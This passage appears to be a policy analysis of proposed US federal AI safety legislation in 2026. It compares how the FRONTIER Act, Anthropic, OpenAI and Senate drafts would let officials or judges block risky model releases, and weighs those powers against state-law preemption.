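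A statute could leave officials with less discretion than they have now. Under the FRONTIER Act, the executive branch, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by emergency order. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The secretary would have to notify Congress of each order within three days and publish final orders with reasons. These limits may help explain why the Foundation for American Innovation, which objected in June to involuntary preapproval, speaks well of the bill.

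These protections have two gaps. Officials could give another reason for a restriction, such as foreigners' access to American technology. And courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds, so the secretary could delay a release for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment.

Anthropic's draft would involve a judge from the start, which is understandable given that the government restricted the company's models in June. A judge is harder for the White House to pressure. But few judges could assess a virology evaluation in a day or two, and most would rely on the same government experts. A reasonable compromise would let the secretary stop a release for about a week while a judge reviewed the evidence in private.

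### Disclosure without the power to stop a release

Other critics think the proposals give officials too little power. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. Representative Ro Khanna has called for certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency, Semafor reports.

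Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, mainly because they worry that people will lose control of such systems. Banning future systems would do little about a current model that helps a novice with a weapon.

Developers now also ask for binding rules, but they differ over what should follow a bad result. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. On 9 September 2026 it urged congressional offices to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Under the OpenAI plan that Khan analysed in June, however, OpenAI would have had to undergo the evaluation, but the evaluator could not have blocked a release over a bad result.

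Amodei's November outline goes further. It includes independent safety testing, with government authority to block models found unsafe, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successors. The outline is compatible with Anthropic's earlier draft if blocking a model still requires a judge's order. A company that supports a power to block may still want very narrow grounds for using it.

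Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a draft in September that would have combined a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws. That looks like a bargain in which companies accept a federal veto in return for a single set of rules. It could be a good bargain for CBRN risks if the override takes effect only once the federal reviewers are ready to work. Otherwise, states would have to stop enforcing their own rules before the federal government could use its power to block models.
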